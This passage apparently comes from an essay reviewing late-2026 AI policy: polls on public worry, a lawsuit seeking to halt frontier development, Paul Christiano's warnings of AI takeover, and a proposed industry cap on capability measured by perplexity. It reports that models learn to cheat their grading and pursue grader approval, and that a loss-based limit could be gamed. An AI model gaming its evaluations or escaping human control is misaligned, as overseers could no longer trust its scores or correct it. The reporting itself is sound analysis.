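Congress had public support for acting. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll that AP-NORC published on 8 October, found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) and found more negative than positive views in all five.

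People can be somewhat concerned about a threat without thinking it likely, and Quinnipiac polled them in the month when Coxon was in the news. Voters have also shown more clearly what they will do about data centres than about superintelligence. On 3 November they sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures on the subject that CNBC counted, but they had no measure on extinction to vote on.

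On 12 November Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the AI division of SpaceX in San Francisco, asking the court to stop further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, they relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and quoted company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Whatever the court decides, the suit weakens the idea that such warnings are good for business. It gives companies a reason to keep their staff quiet, and the public could lose its best-informed warnings as a result.

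On 9 September Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, and wrote that if people built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected they would "permanently lose control of it", after which "most people could die". In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worried that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models were learning to cheat the grading.

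Christiano's explanation fits the evidence from Apollo Research and OpenAI that models can come to pursue their grader's approval. But he gave no figure for "high", and a takeover would not necessarily cause human extinction. In 2023 he had put the chance of most people dying well below the chance of humanity irreversibly spoiling its future. If 2029 ends without a takeover or anything resembling one, critics can fairly count the warning against him.

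### A limit on how capable AI may become

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

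Such an agreement needs a measure of ability, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives a probability of ½ to the word that actually comes next and ⅛ to the word after that. These multiply to 1/16, and the square root of that, ¼, is the typical probability per word. Perplexity is 1 divided by this figure, so here it is 4, as if the model were choosing between four equally likely words each time.

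The measure is attractive because it gives a single number that does not depend on anyone's choice of exam questions, and because it reflects the recent speed-up in AI. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the logarithm of the perplexity of OpenAI's models, known as the loss, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it had from 2022 to 2025.

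Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan, who had helped to show in 2020 that a language model's loss falls predictably as developers use more computing power, argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. He also argued that a limit based on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results. Such training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it any better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models in these ways. Christiano blames the same kind of training for teaching models to cheat.

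Kaplan objected to the proposed measure but not to the idea of a limit, and he offered to work with OpenAI on a better measure. He also published Anthropic's perplexity figures, which gave a competitor some of the information each company would need to trust the other to slow down.
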